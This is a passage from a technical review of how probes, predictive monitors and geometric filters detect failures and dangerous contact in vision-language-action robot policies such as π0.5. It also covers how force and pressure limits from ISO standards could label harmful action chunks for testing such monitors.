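Preparing the monitor for more kinds of change didn't reliably help. It generally did worse when the researchers pooled altered lighting, table textures and passive-voice instructions than when they used only extra objects and paraphrases. Simulated data was more useful. A probe trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs reached an F1 of 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for one that used only the small set of real runs. Neither approach restores the formal guarantee, as Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge, because a change that nobody recorded will eventually occur in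 a household.

### Reading progress instead of failure

A monitor can also learn from successes alone. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on π0.5's backbone to estimate how much of a task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The labels cost nothing, because in a successful run they follow from the clock. The monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat{\zeta}$ with the amount that should remain at time $t$, given the average length $\mu$ of successful runs:

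$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average. After 12 seconds, 40 percent of the task should remain. If the probe reads 65 percent, the score is 0.25, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.2 raises an alarm.

In a simulated test with six tasks and 600 rollouts, this monitor separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.91. SAFE, which unlike this monitor had also trained on 300 failures, scored 0.93. On unseen tasks both scored 0.90, so the examples of failure evidently added little here.

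Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested whether robot training had improved the signal by fitting the same kind of probe to PaliGemma, the ordinary vision-language model from which π0.5 was developed. In this comparison, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on π0.5 and 0.88 on PaliGemma. It also tracked progress better on π0.5, with an R-squared of 0.83 against 0.69. Robometer, a model trained on robot videos to judge progress, reached an AUROC of only 0.81 even after further training on these tasks. The researchers conclude that learning to predict actions produces hidden states that better reveal when a policy is failing.

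The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training on actions. π0.5 had trained on 5,000 demonstrations from the same benchmark, while PaliGemma had seen none of them, so familiarity with the scenes could explain part of the gap. Training PaliGemma on the same images without the actions would be a fairer control. PaliGemma still scored 0.88, so most of the signal is available to a model that has never controlled a robot, and the probes may largely be detecting how far along the task looks.

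In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at ICML 2026, Yang and Mokalla trained probes on π0.5's action expert to read the direction of the arm's movement and the state of the gripper. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest predictor of failure on LIBERO tasks. Patterns in the model's attention to the image also predicted failure, and the gripper probes were weaker predictors. A comparison with control probes trained on random labels showed that meaningful directions mattered.

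A policy with no clear direction may be about to fail, or its confidence may have changed only after the robot had dropped the object or got stuck. Yang and Mokalla summarised each signal over the whole episode, which leaves both explanations open. Repeating the calculation on only the first few action chunks would help to show whether the change in confidence is a cause or a consequence of the failure.

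### How early the warning comes

The monitors differ widely in when they raise the alarm:

| Monitor | Test | Time of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | π0-FAST, LIBERO | After the first step for 40% of failures |
| SAFE | π0-FAST, Franka arm, two examples | After the arm froze or the object slipped |
| SAFE, recurrent version | π0.5, simulation | 53% of the way through, on average |
| Progress probe | π0.5, simulation | 60% of the way through, on average |
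| SAFECAST | All tests | Not measured |
| Confidence in direction | π0.5, LIBERO | None, because it uses the whole episode |

After the first step, the hidden states can reflect only the instruction, the opening scene and the robot's starting position, so a warning from SAFE at this stage must come from recognising tasks or layouts that tend to go badly. Such a warning could help an owner decide whether to let the robot start, but it can't predict a chance slip half a minute later.

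The progress probe has the opposite limitation. At most 100 percent of a task can remain, so with a threshold of 0.2 and an average run of 20 seconds, an accurate probe can't raise an alarm in the first 4 seconds. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, the monitor detected no failures in the first quarter of the episode, 19 percent by the halfway point and 64 percent by the end.

Whether any of these warnings come before the failure depends on when the failure is considered to start. Gu and colleagues report that SAFE often raised the alarm before the moment a human annotator had marked. However, when a robot got stuck or kept missing its grasp, the annotators marked the failure a few seconds or a few attempts later, when they would have taken over, which makes it easier for an alarm to count as early.

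*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether failures are caught in time. Gemini labelled when the mistake first became apparent in each failed run, and an alarm counted only if it came by then. The score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 40 percent. Flagging runs at random on the first step would score 20 percent.

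With GR00T N1.7 in simulation, SAFE's recurrent version scored 63 to 65 percent on familiar tasks, 40 to 41 percent on new tasks and new combinations of familiar elements, and 30 percent on entirely new skills. On a real arm, its score fell from 45 to 25 percent on an unseen task, barely better than flagging runs at random.

SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as failure, so the researchers suspected that it learns too much from the steps after the mistake. Their own probe, VLA-TuG, trains only on the steps up to the mistake. This raised the score for new skills to 39 percent, but did not change it for new tasks of a familiar kind and barely changed it on the real arm (26 percent).

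They also calibrated for both kinds of error, looking for a threshold that keeps false alarms below one limit and timely detections above another, with 90 percent confidence. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure returns none, which is more useful than a threshold with an unsupported guarantee. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the limits. On unseen tasks, though, the false-alarm limit was met in only 40 to 86 percent of the experiments that had produced a threshold, so this guarantee doesn't hold when conditions change either.

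A warning can come before a failure but too late to prevent it. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tested for this by restoring saved simulator states and checking whether the policy could still succeed from each one. With a low alarm threshold, the monitor caught 88 percent of failures while recovery was possible, but it gave false alarms in 64 percent of cases. Raising the threshold cut false alarms to 14 percent, but the monitor then caught 33 percent of failures in time, and the median warning time fell from 190 steps to 70.

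Some failures show no early signs. In one example from *VLA-Scope* (2026), which describes another failure predictor, the robot was moving normally at step 60 and the predicted risk of failure was 42 percent. From about step 68 the robot hardly moved, and it ran out of time at step 220.

### Why failure is not harm

Task failure and harm can occur together, but either can occur without the other. A robot that drops a sponge has failed without hurting anything. A robot can also deliver a glass of water but hit a child's hand on the way, and a mobile robot can reach its destination despite collisions.

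One of SAFE's tasks on the Franka arm was to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. If the blade passed within a centimetre of someone's fingers and the knife ended up on the plate, the run would count as a success. Training would then lower the risk score for that run, and calibration would count any alarm during it as a false alarm. A monitor trained to predict task failure can therefore learn not to raise an alarm when the robot does something dangerous but completes the task.

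Most failures are fairly harmless. Podolinsky and colleagues sorted the 254 failures on their real robot arm by type. The robot never got a secure grip on the object in 57 percent of them, got stuck in 12 percent, and knocked over, pushed away or dropped an object in 9 percent. Even a perfect failure monitor would therefore mostly report missed grasps, and someone who hears those alarms often may ignore one when a glass is about to fall.

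Bhardwaj and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by counting spills as failures in three of their six tasks on a real arm. Their monitor had to distinguish moments after a failure from moments before it or in successful runs, so this tested detection rather than forecasting. The AUROC was 0.92 for carrying an open bag of sweets, 0.66 for carrying an open bag of coffee beans and 0.26 for pouring the beans. They point out that beans can spill by chance during ordinary movements and take up little of the image. A progress monitor can also miss a spill because a robot that pours beans onto the table may still be on schedule. These scores are rough, with only 20 rollouts per task, and a probe trained without the pouring task scored 0.84 on it.

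The right response also depends on the kind of failure. Pausing a robot that can't find the sponge does little harm, but pausing one that is tilting a full mug may cause a spill. VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, and Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the riskiest of the three most likely types. Ahmed and colleagues' named sparse features could be used in a similar way. Neither approach estimates how much damage a failure would do.

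The methods would work with different labels. Engineers could mark each run as harmful or harmless instead of failed or successful, and calibrate the threshold on the harmless runs, which are plentiful. Limiting missed harm is harder because it requires recorded examples of harm. Podolinsky and colleagues used 92 to 120 failures for calibration in each simulated experiment. A similar number of harmful runs would have to come from simulators and from tests with dummies and breakable objects.

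## Predicting what a pending action will do before contact

Even with good labels for harm, a probe can fail because it responds to the situation rather than the action. A linear probe has fixed weights, so it gives each hidden state one score, but the same situation can be safe under one action and dangerous under another.

Suppose a gripper is 10 centimetres from a child's hand and moves towards it at 5 centimetres a second. If it moves for one second, it stops 5 centimetres short. If it moves for three, it reaches the hand after two seconds and keeps pushing. Both motions start from the same state, so a probe that reads only that state has to give them the same score. The distance $d$ at the end depends on the state and the duration $T$ together:

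$$d = (10,\ 1) \cdot (1,\ -5T) = 10 - 5T$$

The first vector describes the state. The hand is 10 centimetres away, and the 1 means it is straight ahead. The second vector depends only on the action. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives their inner product, which is 5 centimetres for one second and −5 for three. A negative distance means the gripper would have to pass through the hand.

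If the hand were 10 centimetres behind the gripper, the state vector would be (10, −1), and three seconds of the same motion would increase the distance to 25 centimetres. As in the fork and microwave example, adding separate scores for the state and the action couldn't reproduce this.

A fixed probe can work late in π0's action expert, where the hidden state already contains the chosen action, but it can't compare that action with an alternative. *ForeAct3D* (2026) deals with the same problem by feeding the policy's action chunk into the part of the model that predicts the future scene.

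### A probe whose weights depend on the action

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues turn this idea into a general definition. Let $x$ be the physical state, $\lambda(x)$ the model's hidden state, and $\mathbf{u}$ a proposed sequence of actions. $F_{\mathbf{u}}(x)$ is the physical state after the robot has carried out those actions, and $\psi$ is a quantity of interest, such as the distance to a hand. The quantity admits linear probing if

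$$\psi(F_{\mathbf{u}}(x)) = \lambda(x) \cdot \gamma_\psi(\mathbf{u})$$

for every state and every action sequence. The vector $\gamma_\psi(\mathbf{u})$ plays the role of the probe's weights, but it changes with the action. If nothing moves, the definition reduces to an ordinary probe with fixed weights.

The researchers compute $\gamma_\psi(\mathbf{u})$ from the action sequence's *signature*, a list of integrals that summarises the sequence. The first-level entries are totals, such as how far a robot drives. The second-level entries also depend on the order of the actions. For example, a wheeled robot that turns left by 0.2 radians and then drives 1 metre ends up about 0.2 metres to the left. If it drives first and then turns, it ends up straight ahead. The totals are the same, but the entry for turning before driving is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in the first case and zero in the second.

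Jeong and colleagues prove that for any finite set of quantities and any permitted error, some $\lambda$ and $\gamma_\psi$ satisfy the equation to within that error. The proof uses the Chen–Fliess series, a relative of the Taylor series. It writes the outcome as a sum of terms, each of which multiplies something that depends only on the state by one entry of the signature. Stopping after level $N$ leaves an error of at most

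$$\frac{C\,q^{N+1}}{1-q}, \qquad q = (m+1)\,M\,\bar{u}\,H < 1$$

Here $C$ and $M$ limit how sharply the outcome can vary with the state and controls, $m$ is the number of control inputs, $\bar{u}$ bounds their size and $H$ is the duration. With $C$ = 10 centimetres, $q$ = 0.5 and $N$ = 5, the error is at most about 3 millimetres. If $H$ doubles, $q$ reaches 1 and the bound no longer applies. The construction also grows quickly. With seven control inputs, five levels need 37,449 numbers for each quantity, while OpenVLA-OFT has 4,096 numbers per token.

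The theorem therefore shows that a suitable representation can exist, but Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that a trained VLA has one. It also assumes smooth dynamics, while contact is abrupt. The force on a glass is zero until the gripper touches it, then rises steeply. The theorem therefore applies better to a robot's approach to a hand than to the impact, which usually determines how much harm occurs.

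The definition also covers only the end of the action sequence. A gripper that hits a hand and springs back within one chunk ends at a safe distance, so a monitor would have to check intermediate points too.

### What OpenVLA-OFT's hidden states add

Jeong and colleagues tested a trained model, OpenVLA-OFT, on one simulated task, which was to put a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug on two plates. At each of 404 moments, they restored the saved simulator state 32 times to run the model's own chunk of eight actions and 31 altered versions of it. The probes used the last layer's hidden states to predict how far each mug would move in each of three directions. The table gives R-squared on episodes held out of training.

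| Probe | What it takes into account | R-squared for mug movement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | Hidden state only | 0.66–0.91 |
| Additive | Chunk, with the same effect in every state | 0.80–0.95 |
| Bilinear (the definition above) | Chunk, with an effect that depends on the state | 0.90–0.98 |
| Neural network on the hidden state, then multiplied by the signature | As above, but non-linear in the state | 0.92–0.98 |
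| Neural network on hidden state and chunk | Any combination | 0.93–0.98 |

The neural networks outperformed the bilinear probe by at most about 0.03, so multiplying the hidden state by the action captures nearly everything the networks could extract.

The bilinear estimate of the mugs' movement predicts their heights after the chunk only slightly better than a fixed-direction estimate, which ignores the chunk. A probe for the current height scores 0.64 and 0.62 on its own. Adding the fixed-direction estimate raises both scores to 0.92, while adding the bilinear estimate instead raises them to 0.95 and 0.96. Jeong and colleagues emphasise the larger gap between the current-height probe and the bilinear result. The fixed direction may do well because the last layer's hidden states completely determine the model's own chunk, and the altered chunks presumably resemble it. Action-dependent weights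 are mainly useful for predicting how an alternative chunk would change the outcome.

All five probes also receive the hidden states, so the results don't show how well a monitor could predict the movement from the chunk and the objects' measured positions alone. They also don't cover force, which is hard to decode from VLAs even when the gripper is already pressing on something.

The researchers also tried to change the motion by combining the bilinear probe with a calculation of how the model's action head, the small network that turns hidden states into actions, responds to small changes. Pushing the hidden state in the resulting direction steadily changed the chosen quantity as intended in 138 of 140 states. The effect was roughly a centimetre per chunk, nearly matching that of the best direction computed with the simulator.

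Pushing along the weights of an ordinary probe for the current position often had the opposite effect. It lowered the mugs instead of raising them, and it moved the white mug away from its plate in all 20 states tested. Buurmeijer and colleagues' minimal controller also pushes along a probe's own weights, but it worked on π0.5, so whether steering this way is safe probably depends on the model and the layer.

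### Predicting a grasp before the gripper closes

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) predicts the result of an action with a separate monitor that receives only the camera images and the policy's action chunk, not the policy's internals. The monitor starts when the chunk will close the gripper within half a second. A frozen image encoder turns the views from three cameras into one vector, and a second network predicts how that vector will change over the next 30 steps (one second) if the robot carries out the chunk. A linear probe then converts the predicted vector into the probability of a failed grasp, much as PRISM does with a planner's hidden state.

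The probe's weights are fixed, but its input vector depends on the action. In the toy case, the probe would receive a predicted view with the gripper short of the hand for one action and against the hand for the other. The prediction network learned from unlabelled recordings, so only the probe needed labelled grasps, about 250 for each kind of object.

The researchers tested ContactGuard on a two-armed robot controlled by the small policy ACT, with 50 live attempts per object. After an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds with the gripper open and then carried on, so they could see whether the grasp would have failed. The table compares ContactGuard's AUROCs with those of three other detectors, and the last column gives ContactGuard's results at the threshold it used.

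| Object | ContactGuard | Current view and chunk | Current view only | SAFE | Failures caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.960 | 0.875 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 88% / 8% |
| Box | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.843 | 0.899 | 100% / 25% |
| Pencil | 0.930 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.763 | 86% / 11% |
| Towel | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.862 | 0.811 | 76% / 4% |

Predicting the future view clearly helped with the cup and the pencil. With the box and the towel, a linear probe given the current view and the action chunk did almost as well, and the differences are too small to mean much with 50 attempts. Two detectors that flag unfamiliar situations scored 0.28 and 0.33 on the box, worse than guessing, so an unusual scene was not a good sign that the grasp would fail.

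To check whether the score depends on the action, Zheng and colleagues kept the images from successful attempts and replaced the action chunk with one from a failed attempt at the same task. The predicted probability of failure rose in 64 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the object. Only the action had changed, so the score does not just reflect how difficult the scene is.

The test is less conclusive about whether the monitor predicts consequences correctly. Successful attempts mostly start with low failure scores, so almost any disruption might raise the scores. Chunks from other successful attempts would have been a useful control. In another version, the researchers repeated the chunk's first action throughout, so the gripper would never close and the grasp would fail. This raised the average failure score by 0.87 for one object but by only 0.02 for another.

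The whole calculation takes about 22 milliseconds, so a warning can come almost half a second before the gripper closes. Like the monitors in the previous section, ContactGuard predicts failure rather than harm. Labels for crushed objects would help it predict harm only if the damage shows in the image encoder's output.

### Detecting danger and choosing a safe action

A detector can have a high AUROC even if it ignores the proposed action. Suppose a policy proposes 16 action chunks next to a crowded shelf, 14 of which would hit something, and 16 over an empty table, 2 of which would. A detector that always rates the shelf as more dangerous has an AUROC of 0.875 over all 32 chunks, even though it can't tell which two of the shelf chunks are safe.

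In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) had π0.5 propose 16 action chunks at each of 46,202 decisions in LIBERO, and used the simulator to label a chunk unsafe if the arm pushed the wrong object, pressed with more than 200 newtons, tilted what it carried too far or hit itself. Five networks that received the chunk, along with object positions, images or the policy's own features, detected unsafe chunks with AUROCs of 0.778 to 0.864. A sixth network that did not receive the chunk also scored 0.864. When the first five ranked the 16 chunks from a single decision, their AUROCs were only 0.551 to 0.560.

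The training data may partly explain this. Only 1,641 of the decisions offered both safe and unsafe chunks, so the networks had few examples to learn the difference from. Ranking improved slightly as Bolla added more of these decisions.

The same test would suit Jeong and colleagues' bilinear probe. Their fixed-direction probe predicted much of the mugs' movement without using the chunk, so much of the variation in movement must be between states. They have 32 outcomes for each state and could check whether the bilinear probe ranks the outcomes correctly within each state.

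Choosing among action chunks does improve safety when the prediction is exact. Bolla copied the simulator's state, ran the proposed chunk in the copy and, if it broke a safety rule, tested the other 15 as well. If those were all unsafe too, the system tried two short lifting motions. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the share of attempts without a violation rose from 70.5 to 94.0 percent, while task success fell from 88.0 to 83.0 percent. Most of the benefit did not require ranking the policy's alternatives, since comparing only the proposed chunk with the two lifting motions came within 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points of the full system's safety on two sets of tasks.

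Real robots have no exact copy of the world, and small errors can make a safety system much less effective. When Bolla added errors with a median of 3.18 millimetres to the objects' positions, the system lost 70 percent of its safety gain on one set of tasks and 34 percent on another. The distance probes on MolmoBot, described earlier, were off by about 13 millimetres even at close range. A monitor that replaces the robot's motion needs far more precise information than one that only stops the robot. To stop the robot, the monitor only has to detect dangerous situations, although it will also stop some safe motions.

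### How far plain geometry goes

A depth camera and the planned path give the distance to an obstacle directly, so predicting a collision may not require hidden states. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) compared several ways to predict whether a robot would collide within its next three steps, using six simulated navigation robots that follow written directions through buildings. At places where nothing had blocked the robot before, the clearance computed from depth images predicted collisions with AUROCs of 0.714 to 0.851, while signals from the policies scored 0.478 to 0.645.

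These policy signals were output scores, not hidden states. They measured how evenly a policy spread its preference over the available moves, how far the top choice led and how likely the policy was to stop. Pham and colleagues say hidden states might still encode the risk. Their definition of a collision also favours predictions based on geometry, because the simulator records a collision whenever its map of free space cuts a step short, however gentle the contact.

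The robot's movement history was an even better predictor of collisions overall on the main benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.862 to 0.981, because a robot that has just failed to move forward will usually fail again from the same spot. But history can't predict the first contact, which is the one that would hurt somebody. A simple guard that combined depth and history removed 62 to 98 percent of collision steps in runs where robots couldn't slide along walls. It also raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points, mostly by freeing robots that would have got stuck.

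For robot arms, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, exploited the fact that a fine-tuned VLA tends to repeat its movements. They ran each of ten skills with π0.5 in simulation and divided the workspace into one-centimetre cubes. For every cube, they recorded the share $E(x)$ of successful runs in which the arm, the gripper or the carried object passed through it. The risk from an object that an earlier skill has left in the way is the sum over the cubes $V$ that it occupies:

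$$o = \sum_{x \in V} E(x)$$

If a drawer fills 200 one-centimetre cubes of space and the arm normally passes through each cube in 30 percent of runs, the expected overlap is 60 cubic centimetres. Across 640 transitions between two skills, this overlap predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.946. Using a single depth image instead of the simulator's exact positions gave an AUROC of 0.944.

In a physical version of the toy case, with a drawer left open, π0.5 hit the drawer and failed in all ten attempts to push a plate, but it turned on the stove in all ten attempts. Qwen4-Max, a general vision-language model, classified nearly every skill behind the open drawer as unsafe. On held-out transitions, it predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.961 for the geometric method. It had information about the scene but not about where this policy usually moves its arm.

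Zhang and colleagues also removed the drawer from the camera images while leaving it physically in place. The arm still hit it in all ten attempts. Over all 640 transitions, removing displaced objects from view reduced the collision rate only from 17.8 to 17.0 percent, whereas physically returning them to their proper positions reduced it to 2.0 percent. π0.5 therefore made little use of visual information about these obstacles. A probe might well detect the drawer in the hidden states, but that would be of little use for predicting the collision without information about the arm's path.

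The method depends on the policy repeating itself, and a more adaptable policy would do so less. It also assumes that obstacles do not move while the skill runs. Geometry alone cannot distinguish a hand from a cardboard box of the same size. Still, nobody appears to have tested whether a hidden-state probe would do better on the same transitions.

### Attention for the target, geometry for the obstacles

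A depth camera can't identify which object the robot is supposed to touch, but a geometric filter needs this information. A filter that kept the gripper away from everything would also keep it away from the mug it has to pick up. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get this information from inside the policy. Their filter, KNOWS, reads a single attention head. Each layer has several heads, and each head determines how much information tokens take in from one another. They examined the heads of π0.5 in four episodes and chose head 3 in layer 12, which attended most strongly to the object the robot was approaching.

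KNOWS outlines the objects with a segmentation model, fits an ellipsoid around each and updates the positions at every step. It then adds up the attention on each object over recent frames and divides the total by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. The object with the highest attention density becomes the target, and KNOWS treats the others as obstacles. For example, if a mug gets 0.3 of the attention and covers 600 pixels, while a plate gets 0.4 and covers 2,000, the mug is the target because its density is higher (0.0005 against 0.0002). If no object's density is clearly the highest, KNOWS treats all of them as obstacles.

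The last stage is a control barrier function, a rule that limits how quickly the gripper may approach an obstacle. If $h_t$ is the gap between the ellipsoids around gripper and obstacle at step $t$, the next action has to satisfy

$$h_{t+1} \geq (1-\gamma)\,h_t$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.2, a 10-centimetre gap may shrink to no less than 8 centimetres in the next step and 6.4 in the one after, so the gripper slows down as it gets closer. KNOWS executes the action nearest to the policy's own that obeys this rule for every obstacle, or stops the arm if no action does.

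Park and colleagues tested it with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles. They compared it with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start but never updated that position. The table averages their results over four sets of tasks. A safe success is a completed task without a collision.

| Obstacle | Collisions: no filter / fixed position / KNOWS | Safe successes: no filter / fixed position / KNOWS |
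|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | 88% / 18% / 24% | 12% / 63% / 60% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77% / 24% / 31% | 20% / 56% / 54% |
| Moving | 76% / 71% / 27% | 21% / 26% / 56% |

KNOWS did slightly worse than the comparison filter with still obstacles and much better with moving ones. The advantage with moving obstacles probably comes more from tracking than from attention, since the comparison filter kept avoiding a place that the obstacle had left. Testing a filter that tracks the objects but takes the target from the instruction would show how much the attention head contributes. Reading the head takes only 0.8 milliseconds of the roughly 49 that KNOWS needs per step.

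The same head also gave an early sign of task failure. In 80 long episodes, the density of its attention on the correct target before the first pick-up separated later successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.89. Attention on the destination, which did not matter yet, scored 0.55.

Many of the remaining collisions have causes outside the model. KNOWS protects only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm can still hit things, and errors in the depth images distort the ellipsoids. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) also protects the wrist and forearm, using five ellipsoids against one moving hazard. *MOSAIC* (2026) instead trains the action expert to attend to places where any part of the arm comes close to an obstacle.

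Relying on the policy's own target is also risky around people. If π0.5 mistook a child's hand for the object it was meant to pick up, the attention head would presumably mark the hand as the target. KNOWS would then remove the hand from its list of obstacles and let the gripper move toward it. A separate person detector could prevent this by keeping people on the list whatever the policy attends to. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies a similar principle. Its learned model ranks the candidate actions but can't approve one that a fixed geometric check has rejected.

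## Testing a danger probe against real outcomes

Handing someone a glass involves some contact, so a filter that keeps the gripper away from people doesn't help much. The danger depends on how hard the robot presses. Suppose researchers have trained a linear probe on π0's action expert to raise an alarm when the robot will press too hard on a hand or a fragile object during the upcoming action chunk. They can check each alarm against a force sensor, but first they have to decide how much force is too much.

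### From a contact limit to a label

To assess harm to people, researchers can start from ISO 10218-2, the current safety standard for industrial robot applications. The latest edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), includes most of an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. An annex lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. The annex is only advisory, but Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that companies installing robots that may touch workers now have to measure the force and pressure of such contacts.

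The standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that can't move away, from transient contact, in which the body part can recoil. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the new edition keeps the limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged and that a transient contact may reach at least twice the force allowed for clamping. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* gives the ISO/TS 15066 limits for the face as 65 N of force and 110 N/cm² of pressure.

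Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of these limits preliminary, because they come from unverified data in the literature. They tested 112 adults, increasing the load on each body part until it became slightly painful. These are some of the limits they propose for the hand:

| Part of the hand | Clamping: force / pressure | Impact: force / pressure |
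|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 150 N / 170 N/cm² | 250 N / 470 N/cm² |
| Palm | 150 N / 60 N/cm² | 330 N / 280 N/cm² |
| Ball of the thumb | 120 N / 60 N/cm² | 260 N / 180 N/cm² |
| End joint of the forefinger | 160 N / 150 N/cm² | 370 N / 490 N/cm² |

A chunk counts as dangerous if it exceeds either limit. For example, a gripper finger might clamp a palm with 100 N, which is below the force limit. If only 1 square centimetre of the finger touches the skin, the pressure is at least 100 N/cm². This is above the pressure limit of 60 N/cm², so the chunk counts as dangerous.

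Contact within these limits can still hurt. Behrens and colleagues set their limits at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds they measured, as ISO/TS 15066 does for some of its limits, so about three quarters of comparable adults would feel slight pain at the limit. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain also began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, but the most that people could bear was above them. However, Behrens and colleagues cite early findings suggesting that bruising and swelling begin only at about three times the pain threshold.

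The limits may also change. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the German accident insurers, reports that the standards committees have received newer measurements. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a successor to ISO/TS 15066, begun in June 2025. Researchers should store the measured force and pressure as well as the yes-or-no label, so they can relabel old trials if a limit changes.

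Whether a hand can recoil makes a large difference to the label. Zanella and colleagues model a collision as two masses with a spring between them. Their equations give a peak force of

$$F = v\sqrt{k\,m}, \qquad m = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

where $v$ is the speed at impact, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, and $m_R$ and $m_H$ the effective masses of robot and body part. Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms moves at 0.5 metres a second towards a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. If the hand can swing back, $m$ is 0.5 kilograms and the force is about 97 N, which is safe for the back of the hand. If the hand rests against a wall, it behaves like an infinitely heavy object and $m$ is 3 kilograms. The force is then about 237 N, well above the clamping limit of 150 N.

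ISO's contact limits cover only people, so researchers would have to set their own for fragile objects. They could squeeze several dozen copies of each object between the robot's fingertips until they break, and set the limit at the force by which 5 percent have broken. If that limit is 12 N for one kind of glass, an action chunk that squeezes such a glass with 14 N counts as dangerous even if that glass survives.

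### Harms without a threshold

No official limit applies to the running example of a child's hand on a shelf. ISO 10218-2 excludes consumer products and any place that the public or non-working adults can access. Behrens and colleagues tested only people of working age. Researchers could count any contact with a child-sized hand as dangerous, but that would be their own judgement.

Sharp contact is another gap, because the limits come from blunt impacts, as Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*. They struck pigs' feet, as a substitute for human hands, with metal edges, wedges and thin sheets in 1,080 glancing collisions. With an unfinished right-angled edge, skin injuries began at 0.78 joules, which a robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms reaches at 0.72 metres a second. Head-on impacts caused injury at less than half the energy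 of glancing ones. Some cuts occurred even at the gentlest settings tested, so the true threshold for edges may be lower.

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found no standard for how a multi-fingered robot hand can pinch or crush. The study by Behrens and colleagues has no measured limit for the neck because the physicians involved considered impacts there too risky, so the researchers estimated one by multiplying the limit for the temple by 1.2. ISO's draft *Safety of machinery*, which covers contact with machinery in general, excludes electrical hazards, extreme temperatures and whatever happens after the first contact, such as a fall caused by a light push.

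Other harms don't come from contact force. A robot that puts a fork in the microwave or hands a knife to a child may touch everything gently. Researchers would need separate labels for such events, and a probe that passes a test on pressing force may still miss all of them.

### Carrying out the chunk where nobody can get hurt

Getting the labels requires running the robot's chunks against an instrumented hand. DGUV describes a collision-measuring device that mimics the mechanical properties of the human body. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured collisions between a robot arm and a commercial gauge ten times at each of five speeds, then derived a maximum speed for each body part. Force determined the limit when the arm moved towards the operator. Pressure also mattered when the arm moved downwards, where it could squeeze a hand, so a test of the probe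 needs to measure both force and pressure.

The dummy hand should have realistic skin so that it looks like a hand to the camera. It should swing back in half the trials and rest against a fixed block in the other half. For fragile objects, the force sensors should be in the gripper's fingers. A motion-capture system can record the smallest distance between the robot and the hand, which distinguishes a miss of 5 millimetres from one of 50 centimetres.

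Before the first trial, the researchers fix the probe's layer, weights and threshold. In each trial, the model computes a chunk of actions before the robot has touched anything, and the researchers save the hidden states, the chunk and the probe's score. The robot then carries out exactly that chunk, however high the score. A program without access to the score labels the trial by comparing the sensor readings with the limits. If an object may have cracked, someone who doesn't know the score inspects it.

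The sensors need to keep recording after the chunk ends. A π0 robot carries out 25 actions in half a second, and ISO/TS 15066 counts only contacts shorter than half a second as transient, so a recording that stops with the chunk is too short to show whether a contact is transient. The arm could hold its last commanded position for another second to show whether it has trapped the hand. In normal use the next chunk might release the hand, so holding the arm still makes the label somewhat strict.

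Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the robot's built-in protection on during trials. Bricher and Müller's arm stopped when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton metres, which limited the forces they measured. Trials with such protection on measure the harm the complete robot would do, while turning it off shows what the action chunk would do by itself, which is closer to what the probe can predict.

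### What simulated benchmarks measure

Physical trials are slow, so most of the training data would probably come from simulators. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, built a benchmark that already records much of what is needed. It has 66 tabletop scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps. At every step, the simulator computes a safety margin for each relevant hazard. For contact force, the margin is

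$$q = F_{\text{allowed}} - F_{\text{measured}}$$

A negative margin is a violation, and a small positive margin is a warning. For example, if the force limit is 10 N and warnings start at 7 N, a contact of 8 N has a margin of 2 N and counts as a warning. The benchmark also measures clearance, distance from hot regions, distance between a robot's two arms, and whether the robot performs steps in the right order.

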